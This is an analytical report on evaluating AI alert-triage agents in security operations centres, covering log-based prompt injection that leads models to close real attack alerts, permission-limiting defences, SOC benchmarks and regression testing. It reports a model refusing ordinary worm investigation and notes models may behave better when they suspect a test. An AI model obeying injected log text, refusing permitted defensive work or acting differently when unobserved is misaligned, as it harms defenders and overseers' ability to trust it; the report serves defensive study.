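An outsider testing a company's SOC doesn't see the verdicts and learns only whether someone removes him, perhaps days later. But a well-funded attacker can buy the product, break into the account of a small company that uses it, or practise on a similar model. Such practice carries over to some extent. Canale took 227 texts written against the Gemini models and replayed them to a small model trained for triage. Without the added texts, that model closed five of 34 attacks. When the attacker could pick the best text for each attack, it closed 11.

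Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Around four fifths of the adaptive attempts made the Gemini models call the case malicious. David C recommends logging enough of a system's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice an attacker refining an attack, and this result suggests that those logs will often contain signs of one. The chance of detection is also the best reason to value adversarial testing, even though it can't prove safety. If testing and repair raise the number of attempts an attacker needs from one to 20, the SOC gets 19 extra chances to detect the attack. Vendors could show this by reporting the success rate after one, ten and 100 adaptive attempts instead of a single percentage.

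### Flaws found after release

Before language models were common, outsiders had already found ways to make security software overlook threats. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber studied a Cylance antivirus product that used machine learning to judge files. They found that adding text from a popular video game to malicious files made the product accept most of those they tried, even though the text didn't change what the files did. Cylance's model was very different from today's, but it failed in a familiar way, because harmless-looking material that the attacker could add freely outweighed the evidence of an attack.

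The closest recent case is Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google's customers run their cloud systems. In *The Trifecta*, the security company Tenable reports that attackers could inject instructions into the assistant through logs. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could send the targeted organisation a crafted request that placed instructions in its log files, where the assistant would read them if a user asked it to explain the logs. Google has fixed the flaw. Cloud Assist isn't a triage agent, but the attack took the path that Pandey and Bhujang describe, from web request to log to model, and it was possible in a released product from a company with large security teams.

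Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks* that researchers at the AI Now Institute built a proof-of-concept exploit to show that common AI tools used for security could themselves become a danger.

Well-documented injection flaws are much harder to find in SOC vendors' own triage agents. This may be because the vendors' tests work, or because flaws go unnoticed or unreported. A wrongly closed alert is hard to spot, vendors can fix a hosted service without telling anyone, and some contracts forbid customers to publish what they find.

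Researchers may also have little incentive to look. When Shah reported to Google that the log format had defeated Model Armor, the company replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around the safety guardrails in its AI products, however serious. That policy is defensible, given how many such bypasses exist, but it means buyers can infer very little about the number of flaws from the number of public reports.

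### Limiting what a manipulated feature can do

If attackers can search longer than testers, and some of their successful attacks produce what look like ordinary explanations, a vendor may never be able to show that its feature resists manipulation. Defenders can still limit in advance what manipulation can achieve, which is the strongest argument for putting design ahead of testing. David C tells designers to plan for the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the feature's tools. An engineer can work that out from the list of permissions, without estimating how often manipulation succeeds.

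A permission check is also far easier to test than a model. Ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request every time, so testers can rely on the results when they send it forbidden requests. Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee that consistency. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports the view of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the training organisation SANS that such instructions are only suggestions. They want software to refuse every action that nobody has specifically allowed. Shah's results support this view. When the agents were told to investigate but not fix anything, most models ran the attackers' commands in none or almost none of the trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30 per cent. It could not have run any if it had only been able to read logs.

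David C relays a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. In a SOC, outsiders write part of almost every alert, and no outsider is allowed to close one. A triage agent that strictly followed the rule could sort these alerts and add notes but not dismiss them, and dismissing false alarms is a large part of what customers pay for. Those who favour this approach therefore need ways to relax the rule without giving attackers the power to close alerts.

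One defense is to keep data apart from instructions. Besides marking untrusted fields, a designer can have one model read the hostile text while another, which never receives it, controls the tools. The reading model can pass on only fixed items, such as an address or a verdict. This protects the tools well, but it requires extra model calls and loses any detail that doesn't fit the fixed form. It protects the verdict much less, because the first model still has to interpret the text, and a convincing cover story can lead it to return "benign", which the fixed form allows.

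Requiring evidence for benign verdicts addresses that weakness more directly. Pandey and Bhujang want a model to cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict, and would forbid it to recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. That check is essential because a model can cite the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. When the small triage models that Canale trained handled attack alerts, 99 per cent of their citations were to real events from the attack, but the models still closed about a fifth of the attacks.

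The evidence also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to. Suppose a log entry contains a claim that an administrator approved some unusual activity, along with a ticket number. Software can check the company's own records to see whether the ticket exists, covers that machine and was open at the time. An invented ticket will fail this check however plausible it sounds. But someone has to connect those records and keep them accurate. In companies where people do routine work without opening a ticket, many harmless alerts will fail the check and go to an analyst.

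Another option is to decide which alerts the model may close before it sees any of them. Canale's recommended system uses ordinary software to give each alert a risk score and sends the riskiest straight to analysts. The rest go to Gemini 4, which may close an alert only if it reports at least 90 per cent confidence. In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, and the system cut false alarms by about two thirds, from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In a separate test where the models could close any alert, they removed about 90 per cent of false alarms but missed between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks that the software had detected.

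The adaptive attacker targeted seven of those 25 attacks and hid none of them. It got the model to close an alert in two cases, but each of those attacks had raised another alert elsewhere. Seven failures offer only limited reassurance, since by the formula above they are compatible with a success rate of 35 per cent. In three further simulated periods, the model missed four of 23 attacks with no adaptive attacker trying to mislead it. Most of the protection came from the model having no power to dismiss 102 of the attacks, and that protection doesn't depend on how convincing an attacker's cover story is.

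Human review is the remaining safeguard. Canale also simulated what happens after triage. When a human reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the system acted on the model's verdicts, the SOC contained only 17 attacks, but in 8.9 minutes and with six reviews a day. Two of the system's 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews would take more than 12 hours, too long for one analyst's shift.

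Microsoft's red team showed that review is also weaker than it looks. An analyst who reads only the model's summary may be reading the attacker's version of events, so a reviewer needs to see the original log entry with the outsider's words clearly marked. That slows each review and worsens the staffing problem. The sensible compromise is probably to fully review only decisions that would be damaging or hard to reverse, and to check a random sample of the rest.

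Even an agent that cannot close alerts can do harm if planted text leads it to escalate decoys, so that analysts reach the real intrusion late. Vendors can cap how many alerts an agent may escalate in an hour, but a cap set too low would hold back real warnings during a large attack. Adversarial testing can help set both this cap and the risk score above which the model may not close an alert, because it can show how far an attacker can push a score up or down before ordinary software stops it.

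## Whether scenario scores predict performance on a customer's network

A risk threshold that works in a staged incident, or an accuracy score measured in one, may be wrong for a customer with a different network. Public benchmarks are useful for examining this problem because their makers publish how they built them. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the analyst's job the model has to do.

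### From exam questions to raw logs

*CyberSOCEval*, from Meta and CrowdStrike, requires the least work from the model, which only answers multiple-choice questions (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025). There are 609 questions about logs of malware running on an isolated machine and 588 about threat intelligence reports. A question can have several right answers, and a model gets the point only if it picks all of them and no others. The models scored 23 to 34 per cent on the malware logs and 43 to 53 per cent on the reports, while random guessing would score under 2 per cent on either. The researchers corrected the malware figures in October 2025 after Microsoft staff reported a bug in the benchmark's code.

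These scores understate the model's ability, since a model that finds three of the four correct options gets no credit. But the model never has to choose which logs to open, a task that takes up much of an analyst's day.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's Azure cloud and kept 57 tables of its logs, in which the model must find the evidence itself. The model receives some details of one alert and a question about another part of the same attack, such as which account the intruder used. It gets no description of what the tables contain, and has up to 25 turns to explore them with database queries and submit an answer.

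A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer can still earn partial credit for clues the agent found along the way. The clue one step before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and each earlier clue 0.4 times as much as the one after it. A model that averages 0.606 may therefore have answered fewer than 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly. For example, it could have answered half of them correctly and averaged 0.21 on the rest.

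The best score has risen quickly from the 0.368 that OpenAI's o4-mini achieved in July 2025. By October, Microsoft was reporting 0.562 for GPT-5. In the version that Wu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, the highest score is 0.606, for Claude Opus 4.5.

CTI-REALM asks for something a SOC could use directly, a detection rule. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *CTI-REALM*, recreated attacks from public threat reports on Linux machines, on Microsoft's Kubernetes service (which runs software in isolated containers) and in the wider Azure cloud. In each of 50 tasks, the agent has to find the relevant report, explore the logs and write a rule that catches the attack. The score is

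R = 0.125A + 0.075B + 0.10C + 0.05D + 0.65E

Five scores, each from 0 to 1, cover finding the right report (A), naming the attack techniques (B), finding the right logs (C), running at least two successful queries (D) and the quality of the rule (E).

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best total score on *CTI-REALM*, 0.637. It earned 76 per cent of the marks for the preparatory steps but 57 per cent for the detection rule, so the total overstates the quality of its rules. According to Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM* page, an LLM judge awards part of the rule's mark, and the judge's makers compared it with human labels on 20 examples. A later update to Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* post adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and gives a top score of 0.685, apparently for that model.

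### What happens when nobody asks a question

In a real intrusion, much of what the attacker does may raise no alert. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that reproduces this. The researchers broke into ten cloud machines and gave each agent a copy of the disk and the alerts from a security product, which had flagged only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions. The agent had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Three LLM judges scored its reports against 280 checkpoints.

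Claude Opus 4.7 came first of 23 models in July 2026, with 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for its repair plans. No model fully solved any of the ten machines. The models averaged 75.4 per cent for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but only 58.8 per cent for the mechanisms that let an attacker survive a reboot or a clean-up, which often leave no running process to notice. A conventional scanner did far worse, with 43.6 and 2.1 per cent, so the agents would have been a large improvement for a company that relied on one.

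Opus 4.7 ranks first only if its refusals are excluded. On every attempt, it refused to investigate a machine infected by a self-spreading software package, apparently because the material triggered its safety training. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine machines. A customer whose agent refused to investigate a worm would probably want to count the refusals. Counting them as zeros would lower Opus 4.7's combined score from 72.4 to about 65 per cent and put it in seventh place.

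*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests AI agents without giving them an alert or a question to start from. The agents are given a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked to flag the exact times of malicious events. The attacks come from public recordings, with the times shifted and the names changed. In April 2026, the best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average.

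The pass mark uses a different measure. Attack specialists sort an intruder's actions into "tactics", such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine, and a model passes if it finds at least half of the malicious events in every tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it in none. CIO Influence also reports that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46 per cent of the attack evidence per tactic, which seems hard to reconcile with 3.8 per cent.

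Both figures can be right if a few tactics produce most of the events. The invented campaign in the table has 1,000 malicious events.

| Tactics | Events in each | Flagged in each | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tactics | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Three tactics | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Four tactics | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| One tactic | 940 | 8 | 1% |

The model flags 38 events, or 3.8 per cent. It meets the threshold on five of the 13 tactics, and its average recall per tactic is 46 per cent. The real distribution is surely less even, and the benchmark may count evidence differently for the two figures, but the example shows why neither figure is enough alone. An analyst who learns of four out of five password thefts has a good chance of noticing the intrusion, but one who has to list every machine the intruder touched also needs the 96 per cent of events that the model missed.

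Chona and colleagues call their pass mark the minimum for unsupervised use in a security operations center (SOC). That standard is reasonable for an agent that hunts through raw logs alone, but few SOCs work that way. The test's answer key comes from detection rules written in Sigma, a public format, so ordinary software running the same rules should find most of the events before a triage agent starts work.

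Simbian, which made the benchmark, also has a commercial interest because it sells AI agents for SOCs. Simbian says in its announcement that language models fail at defence "without a sophisticated harness", meaning the software around the model, which is what the company sells. The result may still be right, but testing a model with a database and little else is the comparison that flatters Simbian's products most. The cost per run also varied a lot, averaging $17.98 with Opus 4.6 and $0.19 with Gemini 3 Flash, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

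None of the scores on these five tests comes from a model released in autumn 2026. Given how fast the ExCyTIn scores rose, the newest models would probably do better, so the figures are poor evidence of what AI cannot do now.

Future scores will also need more careful interpretation, because the makers of these tests want developers to train models on them. Chakraborty and colleagues designed the partial marks in CTI-REALM to serve as a training signal as well, and Microsoft says its in-house security models rely on feedback from ExCyTIn. A model trained on a benchmark may have become better at investigating, or it may have learned patterns specific to one fictional company, and readers can't tell which from its score on that benchmark.

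### The same model in a different agent

ALERT-BENCH most closely resembles the work of a triage agent. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a staged attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Each agent received one alert, searched the surrounding logs with a fixed set of tools, and either dismissed or escalated it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack.

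The researchers built five agents on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, using common ways of organising an agent's work. The simplest agent, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, did best, missing 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2 per cent. Two others reviewed their own verdicts before answering. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132.

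The search records suggest that the agents missed so much because they treated empty results as evidence that nothing had happened. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 30.3 per cent of the attack alerts when it found at least one record, and 98.6 per cent when its searches returned nothing. But an empty result may also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a machine's name.

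Tsegai and colleagues then designed another agent, AIDA, to address these failures. One copy of the model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second copy, which receives the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, checks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more evidence, and it requires stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same arrangement.

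The miss rate fell by more than 90% with the same model, so a benchmark score for the model inside a product may be a weak predictor of the product's performance.

AIDA's score is also somewhat suspect. Its designers tested it on the same alerts whose failures had guided the design, and those alerts are unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules, which fire when a web server rejects malformed or failed requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. Someone who knew this could beat AIDA on both detection and false alarms without using AI, by escalating everything from those two rules and dismissing the rest, which would catch 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

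The same trick would quickly fail on a real company's website, where broken links, badly written apps and search engine crawlers cause rejected requests all day. The agents didn't know about the pattern, so they can't have exploited it deliberately. But a design that tends to escalate odd web traffic would score very well on this sample and could overwhelm a real SOC with false alarms.

### What a staged network leaves out

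People who stage an attack also decide, often without noticing, what ordinary activity surrounds it. The easy pattern in ALERT-BENCH is one example of this general problem.

Wu and colleagues measured part of this effect by changing the data their agent could search. GPT-4o scored 0.459 when the database held only alerts, 0.260 when it also held the raw logs, which contain far more irrelevant activity, and 0.213 when it held only the raw logs. When the database covered a continuous 44 days instead of just the hours around each attack, these scores fell to 0.382, 0.248 and 0.184.

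These drops probably understate the effect of a longer history, because many questions mention when something happened, which helps the agent skip the other weeks. The score with alerts alone is high partly because the researchers took the answers from the alert tables. Even so, one model's score more than halved when the answers were harder to find. A customer with noisy logs and weak detection rules should expect results nearer the lower figures than the headline one.

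Staged logs are also cleaner than a customer's. Chakraborty and colleagues removed personal information and the names of sensitive resources from the CTI-REALM data before giving the agents access, partly to protect privacy and avoid giving away answers. But analysts often use names to recognise that a machine belongs to the payroll department or that an account runs the nightly backup.

Real logs also have gaps. A laptop may have been offline, or the company may never have connected its firewall to the SIEM. Searches of a missing log source come back empty, and the agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to treat empty results as a sign that nothing was wrong. An agent that does well on a fully connected test network could therefore dismiss more attacks at a customer with incomplete logs, even if the agent and the attackers were the same. A tester can check this by disconnecting one log source and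 rerunning existing incidents.

Most of the attacks in these tests are already well known. ExCyTIn includes a recreation of a 2021 ransomware campaign, and CTI-REALM starts from published reports. A model may have read about these attacks in training even if it has never seen the benchmark's logs. In SecRespond, the easiest machine was the one that attackers had entered through Log4j, a well-known software flaw from 2021, and Wang and colleagues put this down to the models' familiarity with it. Disguising names and dates, as Chona and colleagues did, stops a model from reciting an answer, but the model can still recognise a famous technique, an advantage it would not have against a new one.

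Most of these tests also run on one company's products. ExCyTIn and CTI-REALM both use logs from Microsoft's products, and CTI-REALM also requires queries in Microsoft's own query language. Their scores are less useful to a customer with Splunk, another vendor's laptops and a third vendor's cloud than to one who buys everything from Microsoft. Microsoft reports average CTI-REALM scores of 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 in the cloud, which gives some idea of how much the setting can matter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all the cloud tasks are in the hardest category.

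The share of alerts that are real attacks differs even more. In ALERT-BENCH it is 18 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the alerts AIDA escalated were real. If only one alert in a thousand were real and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, about 8 per cent of its escalations would be real, for the reasons given in the earlier base-rate calculation.

The differences described so far all make the staged score look too good, but local habits can have the opposite effect. Tsegai and colleagues point out that many alerts correctly match suspicious behaviour that is legitimate in that company, and only someone who knows the company can tell. A staged network has no such habits to learn, because its harmless activity comes from a script. On a real network, an agent with access to old cases can learn, for example, that an administrator restarts the same server every Friday. Elastic's agents agreed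 with its analysts far more often once they had that kind of context, with no change of model. In CTI-REALM, tips written by people closed about a third of the gap between a small model and a much larger one. A product that learns well from its surroundings may therefore perform better after a few months at a customer's site than any first-day test suggests.

Deason and colleagues warn that a score on their benchmark does not predict accuracy in production, and they recommend that organisations build test sets from their own data. They think the scores can still show which of two models reasons better about security.

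That more modest claim is plausible for large differences, but a difference that is large on one task can be small on another. Reducing GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by nearly 19 points on ExCyTIn but by only about two on CTI-REALM, where the medium setting scored slightly higher than either. These results favor paying for the extra reasoning in an investigation agent, but perhaps not in a rule-writing agent, so a buyer who knew only one of the benchmarks could easily choose the wrong setting for the other job.

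Microsoft promised in October 2025 to offer versions of ExCyTIn based on the threats in each customer's own systems. Such a test would account for the customer's log formats and some of its local habits, but it would still need known answers, which are hard to get from a customer's real history.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Those evaluations check whether a model behaves well when it has an opportunity to misbehave, so a model that recognises one could behave better than it otherwise would. This is less of a concern in routine triage, where a model gains nothing obvious by reading logs carefully in a test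 and carelessly at a customer's site. It seems more likely that a model would notice artificial details, such as an invented company name or staff accounts all created on the same day, and infer that the attack was staged. It may then call a doubtful alert malicious when it would have dismissed the same alert at a real company. Testers can look for this by adding staged incidents to a live queue and comparing the verdicts with those from the laboratory. The institute's finding matters more for agents that can disable accounts or change settings, because vendors need to know how those agents behave when they think nobody is checking.

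### Trials with analysts

Most customers will have an analyst use the feature, and the analyst may catch its mistakes or accept them. Only a trial with people can show which happens.

Deason and colleagues summarise an early study that Oniagbi conducted in a simulated SOC in 2024. Help from a language model sped up the first stage of triage and reduced analysts' mental load. The model worked better as an assistant than alone.

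Microsoft sponsored the best-known randomised trials, and its own economists ran them. In the first, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2023) had outside participants log in to a copy of Defender built for the experiment to summarise incidents, analyse scripts, write reports and choose responses. Some participants had Security Copilot and others did not. A second round in January 2024 used experienced security professionals, who were 22 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate with Copilot. Novices gained much more in accuracy, as one would expect if the tool mainly supplies knowledge that experts already have, so a SOC can't assume that a result from one group applies to the other.

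Because participants were randomly assigned, it is fairly safe to credit Copilot with the difference. But they worked in Microsoft's own product on incidents Microsoft had prepared, not on a real network, so these trials share most of the limits of a staged benchmark. The version of Copilot they used was also built on models that are now several generations old.

Bono reported a trial of the Phishing Triage Agent in 2025. Analysts sorted user-reported emails with or without the agent's verdicts and explanations. Analysts who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate.

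Both figures may partly reflect the order of the queue, because the agent moved the emails it classified as malicious to the front. An analyst who starts with the likeliest attacks will find more of them per minute even if their judgement is no better. This advantage shrinks if the team reads the whole queue by the end of the day, but it is a real benefit for a busy SOC that never reaches the end.

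The 77 per cent is a relative improvement. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, the group without the agent can't have been right more than about 56 per cent of the time, because a higher figure would put the group with the agent above 100 per cent. That seems low for a trained team with its usual tools. A SOC whose analysts already judge nine emails in ten correctly could not improve by that much.

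Bono also found that the analysts didn't simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts and spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails. This is encouraging, given how easily Microsoft's red team got past human approval elsewhere. But mistaking a malicious email for a harmless one is more dangerous than the reverse, and analysts who concentrate on the front of the queue have less attention for an attack that the agent has placed at the back.

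Evidence from customers' own networks is scarcer. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared organisations before and after they adopted Microsoft's Copilot and found that adoption was associated with a 30 per cent fall in the average time to resolve an incident. The study covered real staff handling real incidents, which the trials did not, but it lacked the trials' random assignment, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out other causes. For example, a company might hire analysts or tidy up its detection rules in the same quarter that it buys Copilot.

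Time to resolution is also a risky measure of a triage tool, because a SOC can improve it by making mistakes. If someone wrongly closes an attack as a false alarm after two minutes, the average is lower than if an analyst had properly investigated it for two days. To find out whether customers are safer, researchers would have to review a random sample of closed incidents and count the missed attacks.

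## Whether a test result survives changes to the product

A test score describes an AI feature as it was when it was tested. A customer who relies on an old score needs to know what has changed since then and whether anyone would have noticed if the feature had got worse.

### What changes and who changes it

A triage agent's verdicts depend on at least seven things that can change after release. One is detection content, the rules and other data a product uses to recognise attacks.

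| What changes | Who changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor, model provider or customer | The provider retires an old version |
| Provider's safeguards | Model provider | A stricter filter blocks a prompt that quotes malware |
| Prompts | Vendor, and analysts who save lessons | A new instruction asks for shorter answers |
| Tools | Vendor, and the services the tools query | A look-up service starts rejecting requests |
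| Detection content | Vendor and customer | A new rule raises a kind of alert the agent has never handled |
| Customer's data | Customer | A firewall stops sending logs |
| Attackers' methods | Attackers | Cover stories begin to imitate approved maintenance |

The vendor can test its own prompts and rules before releasing them, but it may never learn that a customer's firewall has stopped sending data. The customer may also not notice what the vendor changes. In version 9.3, for example, Elastic replaced the default model behind its built-in connection and automatically moved existing configurations to the new one. Customers didn't have to do anything to keep the feature running, but any tests they had run on the old default no longer applied to the model they were using.

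Many security vendors rent their models from another company, which can change the service at short notice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a US government order and had to disable the model for every customer, as it announced the same day. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The model kept its name, so a test record that listed only the name would not show whether the test was run before or after the change.

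A security vendor's software would record a model's refusal as a success if it counted only errors. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a successful response rather than an error, and harmless security work can trigger one. The response is empty if a classifier steps in before the model has written anything.

Developers can have a different Claude model answer refused requests. By default Anthropic chooses the substitute, and later requests in the same conversation can go straight to it for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a vendor that doesn't record it could believe that Fable 5 judged every alert when an older model judged some of them. Those would probably be the alerts with the most hostile content, since the classifier screens for it.

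A provider could also limit a model without any visible sign. Under Anthropic's original policy, Fable would give less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic made the restriction visible after an outcry. The policy didn't concern security work, but a vendor would have found it very hard to detect a similar one that did.

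### One product, many models

Elastic's score table, published in November 2026, is the best public evidence of how changing the model affects test results. It covers 55 models running in the same product, and the table below shows six of them. "Agent tasks" is the average score across seven capabilities, including alert analysis, and the overall score is the average of the three columns before it.

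| Model | Alert analysis | Agent tasks | Attack Discovery | Automatic Migration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.00 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 9.13 | 9.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.00 | 8.90 | 9.30 | 9.52 | 9.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.00 | 8.70 | 6.00 | 8.75 | 7.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 8.17 | 7.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.00 | 8.90 | 6.30 | 6.54 | 7.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0.00 | 7.50 | 5.53 |

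Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, beat the much newer Opus 5.5 by two points overall. The two tied on agent tasks, so the whole gap comes from grouping alerts into attacks and translating detection rules. In the translation test, Sonnet 4.5 earned 49.5 of the 52 points and Opus 5.5 earned 34.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on average score, but Opus 5.5 scored two points lower on alert analysis and two points higher on writing automated workflows. A SOC that uses the agent only for triage would have had worse results after switching to Opus 5.5. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Sol would have hurt its results more, because the alert analysis score halved and fell below the level at which Elastic recommends a model for the task.

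Newer models don't always do worse, since Opus 5 is also newer than Sonnet 4.5 and ties it for first place. But a vendor that swaps in a model because it leads the general rankings, without testing it in the product, could improve one feature and make another much worse.

### Why some scores are zero

Fable 5.1 tied for the best score on agent tasks but got 0.00 on Attack Discovery. Five other models also got 0.00 on Attack Discovery, including its predecessor Fable 5, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash meant for security work. Mistral Large 4 got 8.70 on Attack Discovery and zero on Automatic Migration.

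Elastic doesn't explain the zeros. Under its published method, no model should get a zero on Attack Discovery, because the judge grades that test from 1 to 10 and Elastic says it excludes errors and time-outs from its quality scores. There are three obvious possible explanations, but the public evidence doesn't confirm any of them.

One possible explanation for the zeros is that the models refused to answer. Fable 5 and 5.1 both have safety classifiers, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. But Opus 5 also has classifiers and scored 9.50, and Anthropic doesn't list Haiku 4.5 among the models that have them. So refusals might explain the Fable zeros, but they are a poor explanation for Haiku's.

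The input may also have been too long. Elastic warns Attack Discovery users that sending more alerts than a model can handle may cause an error. In a June 2026 draft of the table, Elastic also listed input length limits as one possible reason for failed tests. But Haiku 4.5 scored 7.00 on Attack Discovery in September, so length alone can't explain a zero two months later unless the input grew or the limit shrank.

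The third possibility is that the answer came in a form the product couldn't read. An Attack Discovery run retrieves the alerts, generates an answer and then validates it. Elastic's *Troubleshoot a run with AI* describes a diagnostic report that shows what went wrong in a failed run. If Elastic published those reports for the zeros, readers could probably tell what caused them.

When an AI feature fails to answer, the remedy depends on the cause. A customer can send fewer alerts if the input is too long, and the vendor can repair a format error, but only the model provider can relax a classifier. Testers also score refusals differently. Vals AI published one set of results for Fable 5 that included the substitute model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, while Artificial Analysis published only blended scores. A security vendor could choose either approach and report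 very different numbers for the same product.

### How far to trust the table

Each agent capability score is based on only three prompts, so a gap of a point or two may mean little. Readers also can't fully check the averages. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro have the same score on all seven capabilities but averages of 7.90 and 7.70, perhaps because Elastic rounded the capability scores.

Some results are unstable from one round to the next. The table below gives Attack Discovery scores from a preview that Elastic prepared in about July and from its September and November tables.

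| Model | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.10 | 9.40 | 9.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | not tested | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 5.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.30 | 3.50 | 6.00 |

Of the 31 models in both the September and November tables, nine had Attack Discovery scores that changed by two points or more. Sonnet 4.5's high score is well supported because it has held for three rounds. Opus 5.5 has been through only one round, and its score of 6.30 might change considerably in the next. Its translation score might too, since GPT-5.4 rose from 5.90 to 9.84 on that test between July and September.

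On agent tasks, by contrast, all 31 models had a higher average in November than in September, though one rose by only 0.03. It is very unlikely that the models themselves all improved in those two months, since they come from rival companies and some are open models already released for download. Elastic more likely changed something they share, such as the agent, the prompts or the way the judge scores. It doesn't say whether it improved the agent, which would give customers a better product, or changed the scoring, which would raise the marks without changing the product.

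The measuring scale has changed before. An older edition of Elastic's *Large language model performance matrix* rated models in words, from "Excellent" to "Poor". The June draft scored different tasks from the November table. It gave GPT-5.4 a perfect 10 for alert triage, while the November table gives it 6 for alert analysis. In *Security llm matrix automation*, an Elastic engineer who writes as spong (2026) proposed updating the table automatically and warned colleagues that the scores might change as they tuned the tests.

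When a vendor changes both its product and its test, it can separate the two effects on the score by running an old version of the product on the new test. If the old version's score rises too, the test has become easier.

### How many scenarios a regression test needs

Suppose a vendor tests its current model on 200 scenarios and a proposed replacement on another 200. The current model gets 190 right (95 per cent) and the replacement gets 184 (92 per cent). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a gain of about two points to a loss of about eight, so the vendor can't conclude from them that the replacement is worse or that it is safe to use.

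The number of scenarios needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates before and after the change. The 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false signal. A fall from 95 to 92 per cent takes about 1,050 scenarios per version. A fall of half a point takes about 31,000, which hardly any vendor will have. Ten updates that each cost half a point could therefore all pass, and the feature would end up five points worse. To catch this, testers should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

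Running both versions on the same scenarios helps a lot because testers can look only at those where one version was right and the other wrong. In each row below, the number of correct answers falls from 190 to 184 on the same 200 scenarios. The last column gives the chance of a split this uneven if the two versions were equally good.

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
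| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 12 | 6 | 24% |

Six new failures and no improvements are fairly good evidence of a decline, even though the totals are the same as in the other rows. If a change breaks 4 per cent of cases and fixes 1 per cent, about 430 scenarios are enough to detect the decline reliably when both versions are tested on the same ones, compared with 1,050 per version when each is tested on a different set.

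Someone should also read the newly wrong cases. If all six are false alarms that the agent used to close and now escalates, analysts will have slightly more work. If they are attacks that it used to catch and now closes, the vendor probably shouldn't release the change, whatever the total.

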